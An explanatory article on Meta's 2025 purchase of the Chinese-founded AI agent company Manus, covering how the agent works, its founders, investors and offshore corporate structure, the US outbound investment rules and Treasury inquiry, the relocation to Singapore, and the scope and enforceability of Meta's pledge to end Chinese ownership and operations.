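# Meta's pledge to end Manus's Chinese ownership and operations

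## Manus and its owners before Meta

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Chinese entrepreneurs working in Beijing and Wuhan launched it in March 2025, and the name is also commonly used for the company behind it. In late December 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. In a statement that Fortune (2025) reprinted, a Meta spokesperson promised that no Chinese ownership interests in Manus would continue after the purchase and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology group Tencent had become Manus's largest shareholder by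 August.

It is hard to say whether a company like Manus counts as Chinese, largely because of how its founders built it and who invested in it.

### What the software does

A chatbot returns text, while an agent takes an action, receives the result and takes another. Xu (2025), in *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*, described a task from Manus's launch demonstration in which the agent compiled a list of properties in safe New York neighbourhoods with good schools from a single simple request. The software has to find the listings, look up crime figures and school ratings, discard what does not fit and write up the rest.

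It does this in a loop, which Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, Ji Yichao (2025), describes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. The language model receives the user's request and a record of everything done so far. It selects one action from a fixed menu, which includes actions such as opening a web page or running a command. Manus performs the action on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), adds the result to the record, and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop runs until the task is complete, which takes about 50 actions on average.

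Much of Manus's engineering went into keeping that loop on course. A language model can drift from its original goal over the course of 50 steps, so Manus keeps a to-do file and rewrites it as the work proceeds. This puts the plan back at the end of the text, where the model is least likely to lose track of it. Manus can drop bulky material, such as the contents of a web page, from the record as long as it keeps the address, because it can then fetch the page again. It keeps failed actions in the record because Ji's team found that a model repeats a mistake less often when the evidence of it is still there. On repetitive work, such as reviewing a batch of 20 résumés, the agent often fell into repeating similar actions and sometimes produced false statements, so the engineers added small variations to the wording and format of the record.

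Manus is built on other companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. Ji's team considered training its own model from open-source foundations but decided against it. Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier start-up, and GPT-3 and its contemporaries had made them irrelevant. Using other companies' models also let the team ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

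Those other companies were mostly American. Ji said at launch that Manus used Claude, from the American firm Anthropic, and adapted versions of Qwen, from the Chinese group Alibaba, as Fortune (2025) reported that March. By January 2026, The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal* (2026) was describing Claude as the main model. Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese companies wherever they are located. ChinaTalk's *Manus* observed at launch that relying on Claude would make the agent illegal to operate in China, so the largely Chinese team that built it could hardly sell it at home.

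The company reported top scores on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but early users told Fortune of crashes and factual errors. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called Manus "a half-finished product", and sceptics dismissed it as a wrapper around other people's models. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had answered that objection in 2023, telling investors that a perfected shell around a big model was "still a big deal". The dispute took on legal significance in 2026, when Chinese officials examined whether this kind of know-how had needed permission to leave the country.

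### The founders

Xiao, a graduate of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, founded Nightingale Technology in 2015 and built two tools for WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. The Chinese company Minglue Technology bought the second. He left Minglue in 2022 and founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that summarised videos and documents and gave users several companies' language models in one place. Ji, who had left high school at 17 to write a web browser, joined in late 2022. The third co-founder, Zhang Tao, was a former product manager at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, according to Caixin's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025).

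Monica targeted foreign customers. Xiao thought the overseas consumer market was larger, and said in a podcast that users there might be five times as willing to pay for software as Chinese users, and could pay in dollars. He also wanted their data, and described the private information the browser extension gathered as one of the company's key assets. ChinaTalk noted that the free version requested permission to log keystrokes.

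In early 2024 ByteDance reportedly offered about $30 million for the company, intending to fold the team and technology into its AI product, Doubao. Xiao refused. The company released a preview of Manus on the evening of 5 March 2025, according to Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down* (2025); most other accounts give 6 March. Access was by invitation, and resellers asked as much as 100,000 yuan (nearly $14,000) for a code, though ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid that price. Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) reports that Chinese state media and the Wuhan government hailed Manus as "the next DeepSeek", a reference to the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable model had startled Silicon Valley in January 2025.

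### Who put in the money

ZhenFund, a Chinese venture capital firm that had already backed Xiao's WeChat tools, was the first investor. Tencent and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) followed. ChinaTalk dates their round to 2023, while others put it in November 2024. The later date fits the reported valuations better, since SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) connects about $10 million from Tencent and HSG with a valuation of roughly $100 million, and ChinaTalk itself gives nearly that valuation for a round at the end of 2024.

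In April 2025, Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm known for early investments in Uber and Snap, led a $75 million funding round for Manus at a reported valuation of about $500 million. The earlier Chinese backers also took part. According to Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, the company later confirmed the $75 million but not the valuation. A Benchmark partner joined the board, and the US Treasury soon began reviewing the investment. Chinese authorities also requested meetings and offered to invest, but Manus turned them down.

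The size of each investor's stake is not public. *Benchmark Invests in Manus*, a post on the blog Interconnected, guessed that Benchmark supplied $60 million of the $75 million. That would have bought 12 per cent of the company if the $500 million valuation included the new money, and 10.4 per cent if it did not. A person close to Manus later told Caixin that Benchmark had been the largest shareholder before the Meta deal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the founders had kept unusually small stakes. Otherwise, either the guess is too low or Caixin's source was counting only outside investors. The combined Chinese stake is not public either, so outsiders cannot say how much Chinese ownership the pledge had to remove.

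### Cayman Islands, Singapore, Beijing

Several companies are named "Butterfly Effect", and it matters which one a report refers to. The Wire China and TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* traced most of them. Chinese registry data in Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025) identifies the owner of a second Beijing company.

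| Company | Place and date of registration | Known owner | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands, date not public | Not public; presumably founders and investors | Parent company |
| Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. | Singapore, August 2023 | The Cayman company, wholly | Develops and operates Manus |
| Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) Limited | Hong Kong, date not public | Not confirmed | Holds Beijing Red Butterfly |
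| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | Beijing, July 2023 | The Hong Kong company, wholly | Research and development |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing, April 2022 | Xiao (28% in early 2025) and others | Monica; early work on Manus |

In this arrangement, which lawyers call a red-chip structure, investors buy shares in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands. The parent makes and sells nothing itself, but owns subsidiaries in other countries that employ the staff, sign the contracts and collect the revenue. The prospectus of Maase, an unrelated group with a Cayman parent and businesses in China, describes that parent as having "no business operations of its own". Chinese technology firms have used this structure for decades to raise foreign capital. The Chinese model developer MiniMax divides its work in a similar way, with research companies in Shanghai and Beijing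 and companies in Singapore that operate its products.

Huang, Hu and colleagues explain two ways an offshore parent can attach itself to a Chinese operating company. The parent can own the company's shares, usually through intermediate companies, or it can use a set of contracts known as a variable interest entity arrangement, under which the Chinese company keeps its own shareholders on paper while the economic benefit passes to the offshore group. Beijing Red Butterfly appears to have been held through shares, with the Hong Kong company in between. Xu reports that the Singapore-registered group owned all of it and used it as the technical backbone for Manus. Beijing Butterfly Effect's link to the Cayman parent is less clear. Xiao held shares in Beijing Butterfly Effect in his own name, so the parent cannot have owned all of it, and no contracts linking the two are public.

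Whoever buys the Cayman parent also acquires the Singapore company and anything else the parent owns, without anyone having to transfer shares inside China. The purchase does not automatically include a Beijing company that belongs to Xiao and other shareholders.

Companies House's *BUTTERFLY EFFECT PTE. LTD* dates the Singapore company to 2 August 2023. The Cayman company owned it, so the founders had an offshore structure well over a year before Manus existed as a product. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, wrote that the parent company re-incorporated in Singapore in 2025, but it was the headquarters and core staff that moved that year. In May 2025, weeks after the Benchmark round, the registered capital of Beijing Red Butterfly doubled from $10 million to $20 million. Registered capital is a commitment by the owner and does not prove that the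 money arrived, but the increase suggests that the group still had plans for research in Beijing.

### Four meanings of "Chinese company"

People who argue about Manus often use "Chinese" for different things, and the answers come apart.

Manus's founders started the company in China, and all of them were still Chinese citizens in January 2026, according to Singapore registry documents that The Wire China cited.

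After April 2025, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund gave Manus partial Chinese ownership. If the citizenship of individual shareholders counts, the founders' shares were Chinese-owned too, and a promise to end all Chinese ownership would have to cover them.

Manus's two Beijing companies were incorporated in China, but its Cayman parent and Singapore company were not. Hong Kong also counts as part of the country of concern under American rules on outbound investment, as the law firm Withers explains in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

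In the spring of 2025 Manus employed many people in China but sold very little there. TMTPost put its headcount in China at about 120 that July. The Chinese edition of Manus it had planned with Alibaba had still not appeared by then, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025). Beijing Butterfly Effect did develop a Chinese version of Monica, Monica.cn, which was still running in January 2026.

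Governments weigh these factors differently. According to the Internet Governance Project, American officials consider a company's headquarters, sources of revenue, ownership percentages, where it stores its data, who controls its algorithms, and its ties to government. A determined company can change most of these. The Chinese order of 2026 gave no reasons, but according to Chambers' reconstruction it rested on where the research began and who did it, which a company cannot change afterwards. Meta's pledge covered ownership and operations, but it could not change the founders' nationality or the work their engineers had already done in China.

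## April to December 2025: the US investment review and the move to Singapore

Manus had cut many of its ties to China before Meta made its pledge. In the summer of 2025, its founders and core engineers moved to Singapore, and the company dismissed most of its other staff in China and blocked access to its product in mainland China. This was within months of Benchmark's investment, which had drawn the US Treasury's attention to Manus.

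### How the outbound investment rules work

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American businesses for national-security risk. The outbound investment rules apply to investment in the opposite direction, from Americans into Chinese technology, so some people call them "reverse CFIUS". President Biden ordered the rules in August 2023, and the U.S. Treasury Department published the final text in November 2024. They took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

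Besides capital, an American investor brings prestige, management advice, introductions to recruits and easier access to later funding. Treasury officials feared that this support would help companies build technology that a hostile government could then force them to share with its military or intelligence services.

CFIUS can examine a deal and clear it, but under the outbound rules investors decide for themselves, usually on legal advice, whether a deal is banned, requires a notice to the Treasury within 30 days of completion, or falls outside the rules. An investor who concludes that the rules do not apply has no duty to tell anyone.

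The rules bind American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They also bind anyone in the United States, as a guide by the law firm Foley Hoag explains. American investors must take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. Covered deals include share purchases, joint ventures, and loans that carry rights typical of a shareholder, such as a board seat.

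A share purchase falls under the rules only if the target is Chinese, does one of the listed kinds of work, and the investor knows both of these things. Knowledge includes whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up, so an investor cannot escape by not asking. For AI, the listed work is developing a system that meets any of these tests:

| Test | Notice to the Treasury | Ban |
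|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed for such a use | Designed exclusively for such a use, or intended for it |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Intended for such a use | No separate ban |

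The ban also covers companies on certain American blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, if they do any of the work that would otherwise require only a notice.

The definition of an AI system is broad, covering any software that runs even partly on an AI model. Companies complained that this would cover every firm that added someone else's model to its product. The Treasury kept the definition but added a note that a company building on another firm's model counts as a developer only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying that model. Removing a model's safeguards would qualify. A further note exempts most fine-tuning (training an existing model a little more on new data), but only when a company does it for its own internal, non-commercial use.

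China, including Hong Kong and Macau, was the only "country of concern" when the rules took effect, as Robinson Cole's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* (2025) notes. A company counts as Chinese if any one of the following is true:

- It has its headquarters, its principal place of business or its place of incorporation in China. The principal place of business is wherever the management mainly directs the company from.
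- Chinese persons together hold at least 50 per cent of its votes, its board's voting power or its equity. Individual Chinese citizens count, unless they are also citizens or permanent residents of the United States.
- A Chinese government body, national or local, holds half of it or has the power to direct its management.

A company that passes all these tests can still come under the rules if it has a stake or a board seat in a Chinese company that does the listed work, and more than half of its own revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to that company. The rules then treat it like the Chinese company itself.

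### Benchmark's two arguments

Several large American law firms advised Benchmark that it did not have to report its investment, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). They argued that Manus was a "wrapper" that built products on existing models and developed none of its own. They also argued that it was not really a Chinese company, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its employees worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. The rules apply only if a company is Chinese and engages in a listed activity, so either argument, if correct, would have been enough.

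The wrapper argument is fairly strong. Manus's software is an AI system under the broad definition, but its makers sold it for tasks such as reviewing résumés and planning trips, which are not among the listed end uses. A capable agent might help someone break into a computer network, but the cybersecurity test depends on what the developer intends. The remaining test is computing power, but Manus trained no foundation model and, as far as is known, used Anthropic's Claude without modifying it. Under the Treasury's note, writing software around an unmodified model does not by itself make a company the developer of an AI system.

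Semafor reports that Manus fine-tuned some of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because Manus sold subscriptions to the resulting product, it could not use the exemption for internal, non-commercial fine-tuning. That exemption suggests that commercial fine-tuning can sometimes count as development, but the rule sets no threshold for how much fine-tuning amounts to "substantive modification."

If Manus's fine-tuning did count, the computation would start with Alibaba's work. The U.S. Treasury Department explains in its commentary that when one model derives from another, the investor must add up the computing power used to train both. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a version with 7 billion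 parameters, that gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ operations,

which is more than seven times the threshold for a notice. The same sum for the 72-billion-parameter version gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold for a ban. Manus has not published which versions it adapted, but on these figures even a small one could have required a notice. The worst plausible outcome for Benchmark on this point was therefore a missed filing. A ban would have been possible only if the Treasury had treated the whole agent as a combination of models and added in the training of Claude, which is hard to square with its own note on unmodified models.

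Semafor raised a different doubt, that a well-funded Manus might advance the field without ever training a model. Ji had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and much recent progress in AI has come from better ways of running models, not from training larger ones. This objection to the policy is reasonable, but it does not help much in applying the rule, which counts the computation used in training and has no threshold for computation used afterwards.

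The Cayman argument is much weaker. A Cayman registration establishes only where a company is incorporated, and the rules also cover where it is headquartered and managed. Manus's founders did not relocate until mid-2025, so in April they were presumably still running the company largely from China. The month after the Benchmark round, the trade publication Foreign Investment Watch described Manus as headquartered in Beijing. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Manus stored its data on Western-run servers outside China, but data storage is not part of the definition.

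Ownership was also a problem because the founders were Chinese citizens, and their shares counted together with those of Tencent and any other Chinese investors. If Benchmark held about 12 per cent after the round, the top of the range implied by Interconnected's guess, Chinese persons would have needed 50 of the remaining 88 percentage points for Manus to count as Chinese-owned. It seems likely that they held this much, since Manus was a young company with Chinese founders and mostly Chinese early backers, but the share register is not public.

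The rules could have covered even a Cayman parent with managers abroad and mostly foreign shareholders, because of where the group spent its money. Manus earned its revenue overseas, so the revenue test probably would not have covered it. But its engineers worked mostly in China. The parent was covered if the Beijing research company did work on the list and accounted for more than half of the group's operating expenses. However, Manus also paid foreign firms to use their models, and those payments may have been large enough to keep the Beijing company's share below half.

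Based on the public facts, the lawyers' conclusion was defensible, but it depended almost entirely on the claim that Manus did not develop any of the types of AI system listed in the rules.

### The Treasury inquiry

By 9 May 2025 the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry, in effect asking whether the rules covered the investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not yet replied. The programme was four months old and the Treasury had hardly enforced it, so nobody knew how officials would interpret the notes on third-party models.

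Accounts differ on what prompted the inquiry. Semafor says it followed criticism from people in the technology industry. Josh Wolfe of the investment firm Lux Capital wrote that the deal "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners assets to China, but said he was not accusing them of being Chinese agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the inquiry to a post on X by Senator John Cornyn. Both may have played a part. The investment also came up at a Senate hearing on 8 May, where Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked whether it served the national interest. Smith called it a good question but did not answer directly, arguing that America should keep bringing the best people to the country and giving them access to venture capital.

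Semafor's reporter thought $75 million was too little to do much in AI research and acknowledged that Benchmark might have a legitimate case. But he thought the process was flawed because the firm could decide not to notify the Treasury.

No outcome is public. The Treasury has announced no penalty or order to sell the shares, and it did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment in January 2026. This silence is weak evidence that officials accepted Benchmark's arguments. The rule generally bars the Treasury from publishing investors' filings, so the public could not tell whether the Treasury had quietly accepted a late notice or found that no notice was required.

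The mood in Washington did change. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta 最新的收购目标是如何化解其与中国关系引发的担忧* (2025), an account of how Manus eased American worries about its Chinese ties, describes the reaction there to Meta's purchase as muted and attributes this to the steps Manus had taken to avoid breaking the outbound rules. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that the signs seemed positive, "at least on the surface".

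Meanwhile, Congress was rewriting the programme. In a letter dated 5 November 2025, lawmakers asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about its implementation and the status of a review that President Trump had ordered (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December, put the rules into statute. They had previously rested on an executive order, which a president can withdraw. The new law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries of concern. It gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, so the existing ones still applied when Meta announced its purchase on 29 December.

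### Why Manus left

The Treasury inquiry is the most common explanation for the move. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Manus relocated to escape American scrutiny. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) adds that the founders also wanted to sell the company for billions of dollars and needed to be acceptable to Western buyers. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor who advises China's commerce ministry, wrote that American investment restrictions had "undoubtedly" driven the company's step-by-step retreat from China. Cui had not expected the restrictions to be so effective.

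The timing partly supports this. In May 2025, after the Benchmark round, the group was still doubling the registered capital of its research company in Beijing, but two months later it was closing its offices there. The inquiry is the most obvious explanation for the change.

But the founders had registered their company in Singapore much earlier, on 2 August 2023, a week before Biden signed the order that created the outbound rules. The Wire China reads the corporate records as a sign that they were already planning a move. They also had commercial reasons, since venture capital was becoming scarce in China and customers abroad paid more. Zhang (2025) cites Singaporean press reports in which the company's head of research named American export restrictions as a critical factor. The inquiry probably turned a gradual move abroad into a rapid one.

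McGuire suggested to The Wire China that Anthropic's ban on sales to majority-Chinese companies was another pressure on Manus, which would have lost access to its main model if it had stayed Chinese. Anthropic announced the ban in September 2025, after Manus had relocated, so it cannot have caused the move, but it gave the company a strong reason not to go back.

The founders were worried about their image in the West even before the Treasury contacted them. Early in 2025, several local governments in China offered to invest, but the founders declined because they feared that government ties would invite scrutiny in Western markets and complicate business abroad. When rumours spread in May that Wuhan would invest, Xiao quickly denied them. A small stake would not by itself have made Manus Chinese under the American rules, but it would have counted towards the 50 per cent threshold and been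 difficult to explain to the Treasury.

### What moved

The relocation took place mainly in June and July 2025. In June the Singapore company changed its address from that of a secretarial firm to a WeWork shared office. Registry documents updated that month listed a home address in the city for Xiao and an identification number of the kind that goes with a long-term visa. The other founders also moved mid-year. In July the company announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore (Fortune, 2026).

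Manus had about 120 employees in China. It transferred about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off most of the others. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites a report by the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the company closed most of its operations in China and dismissed dozens of people. Chambers, however, cites media reports that most of the China-based employees relocated. The figure of 40 is more specific and fits better with the reports of layoffs. By August, according to the Financial Times, the offices in China were empty.

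In December Manus reported 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and Silicon Valley. If only about 40 of them had come from China, Manus must have hired the other 65 or so elsewhere or already employed them abroad. Critics use the term "Singapore-washing" for moving a Chinese company's legal seat to Singapore while much of its substance stays in China. The term fits Manus only loosely, because its legal seat had been offshore for years and it moved its people in 2025.

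Manus also blocked access from mainland China, closed its Chinese-language social media accounts, and shelved the Chinese edition it had planned with Alibaba, which was to run on Qwen. PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Manus had never offered the agent inside China, and the only users it lost there were people who had got in by other means, such as the invitation codes that resellers had traded in the spring. Shelving the Chinese edition was a bigger loss, because it ended any near-term prospect of a domestic market.

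These events did not settle whether the engineers who left had taken controlled technology with them. Chinese officials took up that question only after Meta's purchase.

### What stayed

Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology remained a registered Chinese company. In January 2026 Xiao was still its second-largest shareholder and its legal representative, the person who can bind a company under Chinese law. The Wire China could not establish whether Meta had bought this company along with the rest, but a Meta spokesman said that its Monica.cn service would close.

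The move to Singapore did not change who owned Manus. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund did not have to sell their shares, and the founders kept their Chinese citizenship. With its managers in Singapore, Manus could plausibly argue that its headquarters and principal place of business were no longer in China, and with few employees left in Beijing, it was unlikely to be spending half its budget there. But under the American rules, it was still a Chinese company if Chinese persons held at least half of its shares. Anthropic continued to supply Manus after adopting its own ownership limit for customers, which may mean that the Chinese stake was below half, or only that Anthropic did not count the founders' shares.

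Only a sale could remove that doubt. The outbound rules exempt an American buyer's purchase of every interest held by Chinese persons, provided that the company is no longer a covered business afterwards. It is not publicly known whether Meta relied on this exception, but its promise to end all Chinese ownership and close the operations in China closely matched the conditions.

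## December 2025: what Meta promised

On Monday, 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The next day, as press coverage focused on Manus's Chinese roots, a Meta spokesperson pledged that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI following the transaction" and that Manus AI would "discontinue its services and operations in China".

The pledge is one 25-word sentence. Meta set no deadline, defined none of the terms and named nobody to check the result. How much Meta committed to depends on the deal's structure and on how one reads a few ordinary words.

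### The price and the plan

Meta did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) and the Wall Street Journal both put it at more than $2 billion. The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025) relayed a later breakdown from the Journal, in which Meta's $3 billion total consisted of $2.5 billion for Manus's shareholders and a $500 million pool to retain employees. This breakdown explains most of the variation in reported prices. The Edge Singapore later reported that Meta had paid $2 billion, and Caixin gives the same figure for the August 2026 buyback. That figure may be rounded, or Meta may have held back part of the price.

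On any of these figures, Manus was worth at least four times its reported valuation of April 2025. It was seeking new investors at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached. Its subscription revenue was running at $125 million a year, so Meta paid 16 to 20 times annual revenue.

Talks began in mid-December, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted them finished before the new year. According to Bloomberg, the two sides reached an agreement in about 10 days. That left little time to trace which engineers had written which code in which country, or to ask any government for consent.

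Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service and to build it into its own consumer and business products, including its chatbot, Meta AI. Manus told customers in its post on the deal that subscriptions would continue through its app and website and that it would still operate from Singapore. Xiao Hong became a Meta vice president reporting to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta saw Manus as a product rather than a research project, since Xiao would not work under Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory.

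Meta bought the whole company. Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025) contrasted this with recent deals in which a large technology firm hired a start-up's staff and licensed its technology. After such a deal, the old investors can still own what is left of the start-up. Meta could promise to end Chinese ownership because it was buying everyone's shares.

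### Whether the deal had closed

Reports differ on whether Meta had bought Manus or had only agreed to. Manus titled its post of 29 December "Manus is now part of Meta", and Wang wrote the same day that Manus "has joined Meta". But Bloomberg wrote on 30 December that Meta "has agreed to buy" Manus, and The Decoder paraphrased the pledge as saying that the Chinese stakes would disappear once the deal closed. Four months later, OPB's headline, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), still implied that the purchase had not happened.

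Later events show that Meta did take ownership of Manus. By the end of April 2026, Meta had paid Manus's investors and Manus's staff had joined Meta. In August, several of the former investors bought the company back from Meta.

The closing date is not public, but Meta's accounts narrow it down. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a compilation of the company's filings, shows that on 31 December 2025 Meta owed $2,659 million for businesses and intangible assets it had already acquired. A year earlier it had owed $172 million. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta gave the debt on 31 March as $2,169 million and the cash it had spent on acquisitions during the quarter as $372 million. The value of the acquisitions a company records in a quarter should roughly equal the cash it paid plus any rise in what it owes. For Meta, in millions of dollars, that gives

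372 + (2,169 − 2,659) = −118.

The result is close to zero, and the small negative amount presumably reflects adjustments to older bills. Meta's statement of equity also shows no shares issued as payment that quarter. A purchase of $2 billion or more between January and March would have appeared in these figures, so Meta must have recorded Manus either by the end of December or after March. The later date is unlikely because Zuckerberg was already talking about "the Manus acquisition" on a call with investors in January, so Meta most likely completed the purchase within two or three days of announcing it.

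This is an inference, since the figures cover all of Meta's acquisitions and do not list Manus separately. They are consistent with the change in Meta's goodwill, the amount by which the price of acquired companies exceeds the value of their identifiable assets. Goodwill rose by about $3.9 billion in 2025 after staying flat in 2024.

The deal was therefore no longer a "proposed acquisition" by early 2026 at the latest. The quick closing also affected the pledge, because a regulator can easily attach conditions to a deal that is awaiting approval, and this one was not.

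### Where the pledge appeared

Fortune attributed the sentence to a Meta spokesperson speaking to Nikkei Asia. The Associated Press, whose story ran as Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), wrote that a spokesperson had confirmed it on Tuesday, 30 December. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, named the spokesman as Andy Stone. Several newsrooms thus received the commitment in nearly the same words, which suggests that Meta had prepared it. *China investigates Meta-Manus deal*, a later news story, described it as a clarification that Meta issued as the purchase drew attention online.

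Manus did not include the pledge in its own post, though it came close with the remark about operating from Singapore. Meta's announcement of 29 December probably did not include it either, since the Associated Press quoted the announcement for the product plans but cited the spokesperson for the promise. *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta, describes the product and the plan to integrate it but does not mention China.

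Meta does not seem to have restated the promise in a more formal setting. Newsday reported it in January 2026, citing what Meta had said the week before. When Zuckerberg discussed Manus on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he talked about business customers and advertising tools and did not mention Chinese ownership. There is no known securities filing or undertaking to a government that contains the pledge.

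### Who could have enforced it

No American agency had to approve the purchase on security grounds, so there was no obvious official to whom Meta could have made a binding promise. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and here an American company was buying a foreign one. When CFIUS has doubts about a foreign buyer, it can require the parties to sign a binding agreement with deadlines, outside monitors and fines as a condition of clearing the deal, so promises of this kind to the American government are usually enforceable.

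The outbound investment rules gave part of the pledge some indirect legal force. If Manus was still a covered Chinese company and Meta relied on the exemption for complete buyouts, the Treasury could have fined Meta for leaving any Chinese owner or covered business in place. The offence would have been the investment itself, and Meta's statement to reporters would at most have been evidence of what it knew and intended. If Manus was never a covered company, the rules imposed no such condition.

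Private parties had even weaker grounds to sue over the pledge. The purchase agreement presumably obliged every Manus shareholder to hand over their shares, but only the people who signed it could sue over a breach. Meta's own shareholders can sue over false statements, whether in filings or to the press, if the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Even a $3 billion purchase amounts to only 0.8 per cent of the $366 billion in assets Meta had at the end of 2025. A court would probably not consider the nationality of Manus's former owners important to someone deciding whether to buy Meta's shares.

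In practice, the pledge was a public assurance that only the threat of embarrassment could enforce. That threat had some force, because Meta's executives would have had to explain a broken promise about China at a congressional hearing. But the pledge gave nobody a right to inspect Manus or demand documents. Meta had also made it for an audience worried about Chinese influence, so it gave Chinese officials nothing they might have wanted in return for letting Manus go.

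### "No continuing Chinese ownership interests"

Meta's promise that no Chinese interests would remain plainly required Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund to give up their stakes. The April 2025 funding round also reportedly brought in Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and a firm called Old Friendship Capital. Because the promise set no minimum size, it covered small holdings like theirs and any shares or options that belonged to Chinese employees.

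On a natural reading, the pledge also covered the founders' shares, since the founders are Chinese citizens. Meta did not mention them separately and did not need to, because buying every share in a company includes buying the founders' shares.

It is not publicly known whether the founders received some of their payment in Meta shares. If they did, they acquired a very small indirect interest in Manus, like any other Meta shareholder. Meta was worth well over $1 trillion, so even if it had paid the entire $2.5 billion in shares, the sellers would have owned less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the company. No sensible reading of the pledge would count that as Chinese ownership of Manus. The retention pool also didn't make Chinese employees owners, although it gave them a financial reason to stay.

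The phrase "Manus AI" is harder to interpret because it names a product, not any company in the known group structure. Meta's purchase of the Cayman parent did not automatically include Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, in which Xiao still held shares in January 2026.

If Beijing Butterfly Effect counted as part of "Manus AI", Chinese ownership continued after the transaction and Meta had not yet fulfilled its pledge. If not, the pledge was accurate but did not cover the Chinese company where Manus began. Meta could have removed the doubt by listing the companies it was buying.

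The word "continuing" also limited the pledge to the existing Chinese owners, who would not keep their interests. Meta did not promise never to sell all or part of Manus to Chinese investors later. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund came back in August 2026 because a Chinese order had undone the purchase on which the pledge rested, and Meta had not broken this part of its promise.

### "Services and operations in China"

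Ending services in China changed very little for Manus, which had already blocked mainland users. The pledge turned a commercial choice that Manus could have reversed into a public commitment by its new owner. That had some value, because the abandoned plan for a Chinese edition with Alibaba showed that the founders had once wanted to enter the market.

Monica.cn was the only live service known to be in China. Meta gave an assurance in January 2026 that it would close, which shows that Meta read the pledge as covering more than the product called Manus. The assurance also makes it harder to argue that the Beijing company behind Monica.cn was entirely outside the pledge.

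Meta did not explain whether "China" included Hong Kong, where one of the group's companies was registered. The American outbound rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Meta also did not explain what it would do about mainland users who disguised their location with a virtual private network, or about Chinese companies that used Manus from offices abroad. Chinese companies' use of Manus mattered more in practice once Meta decided to connect Manus to its advertising system. Meta's own apps do not operate in mainland China, but many Chinese exporters buy advertisements on them to reach foreign customers. If such an exporter used Manus from Shenzhen to plan a campaign, Manus would arguably be providing a service in China.

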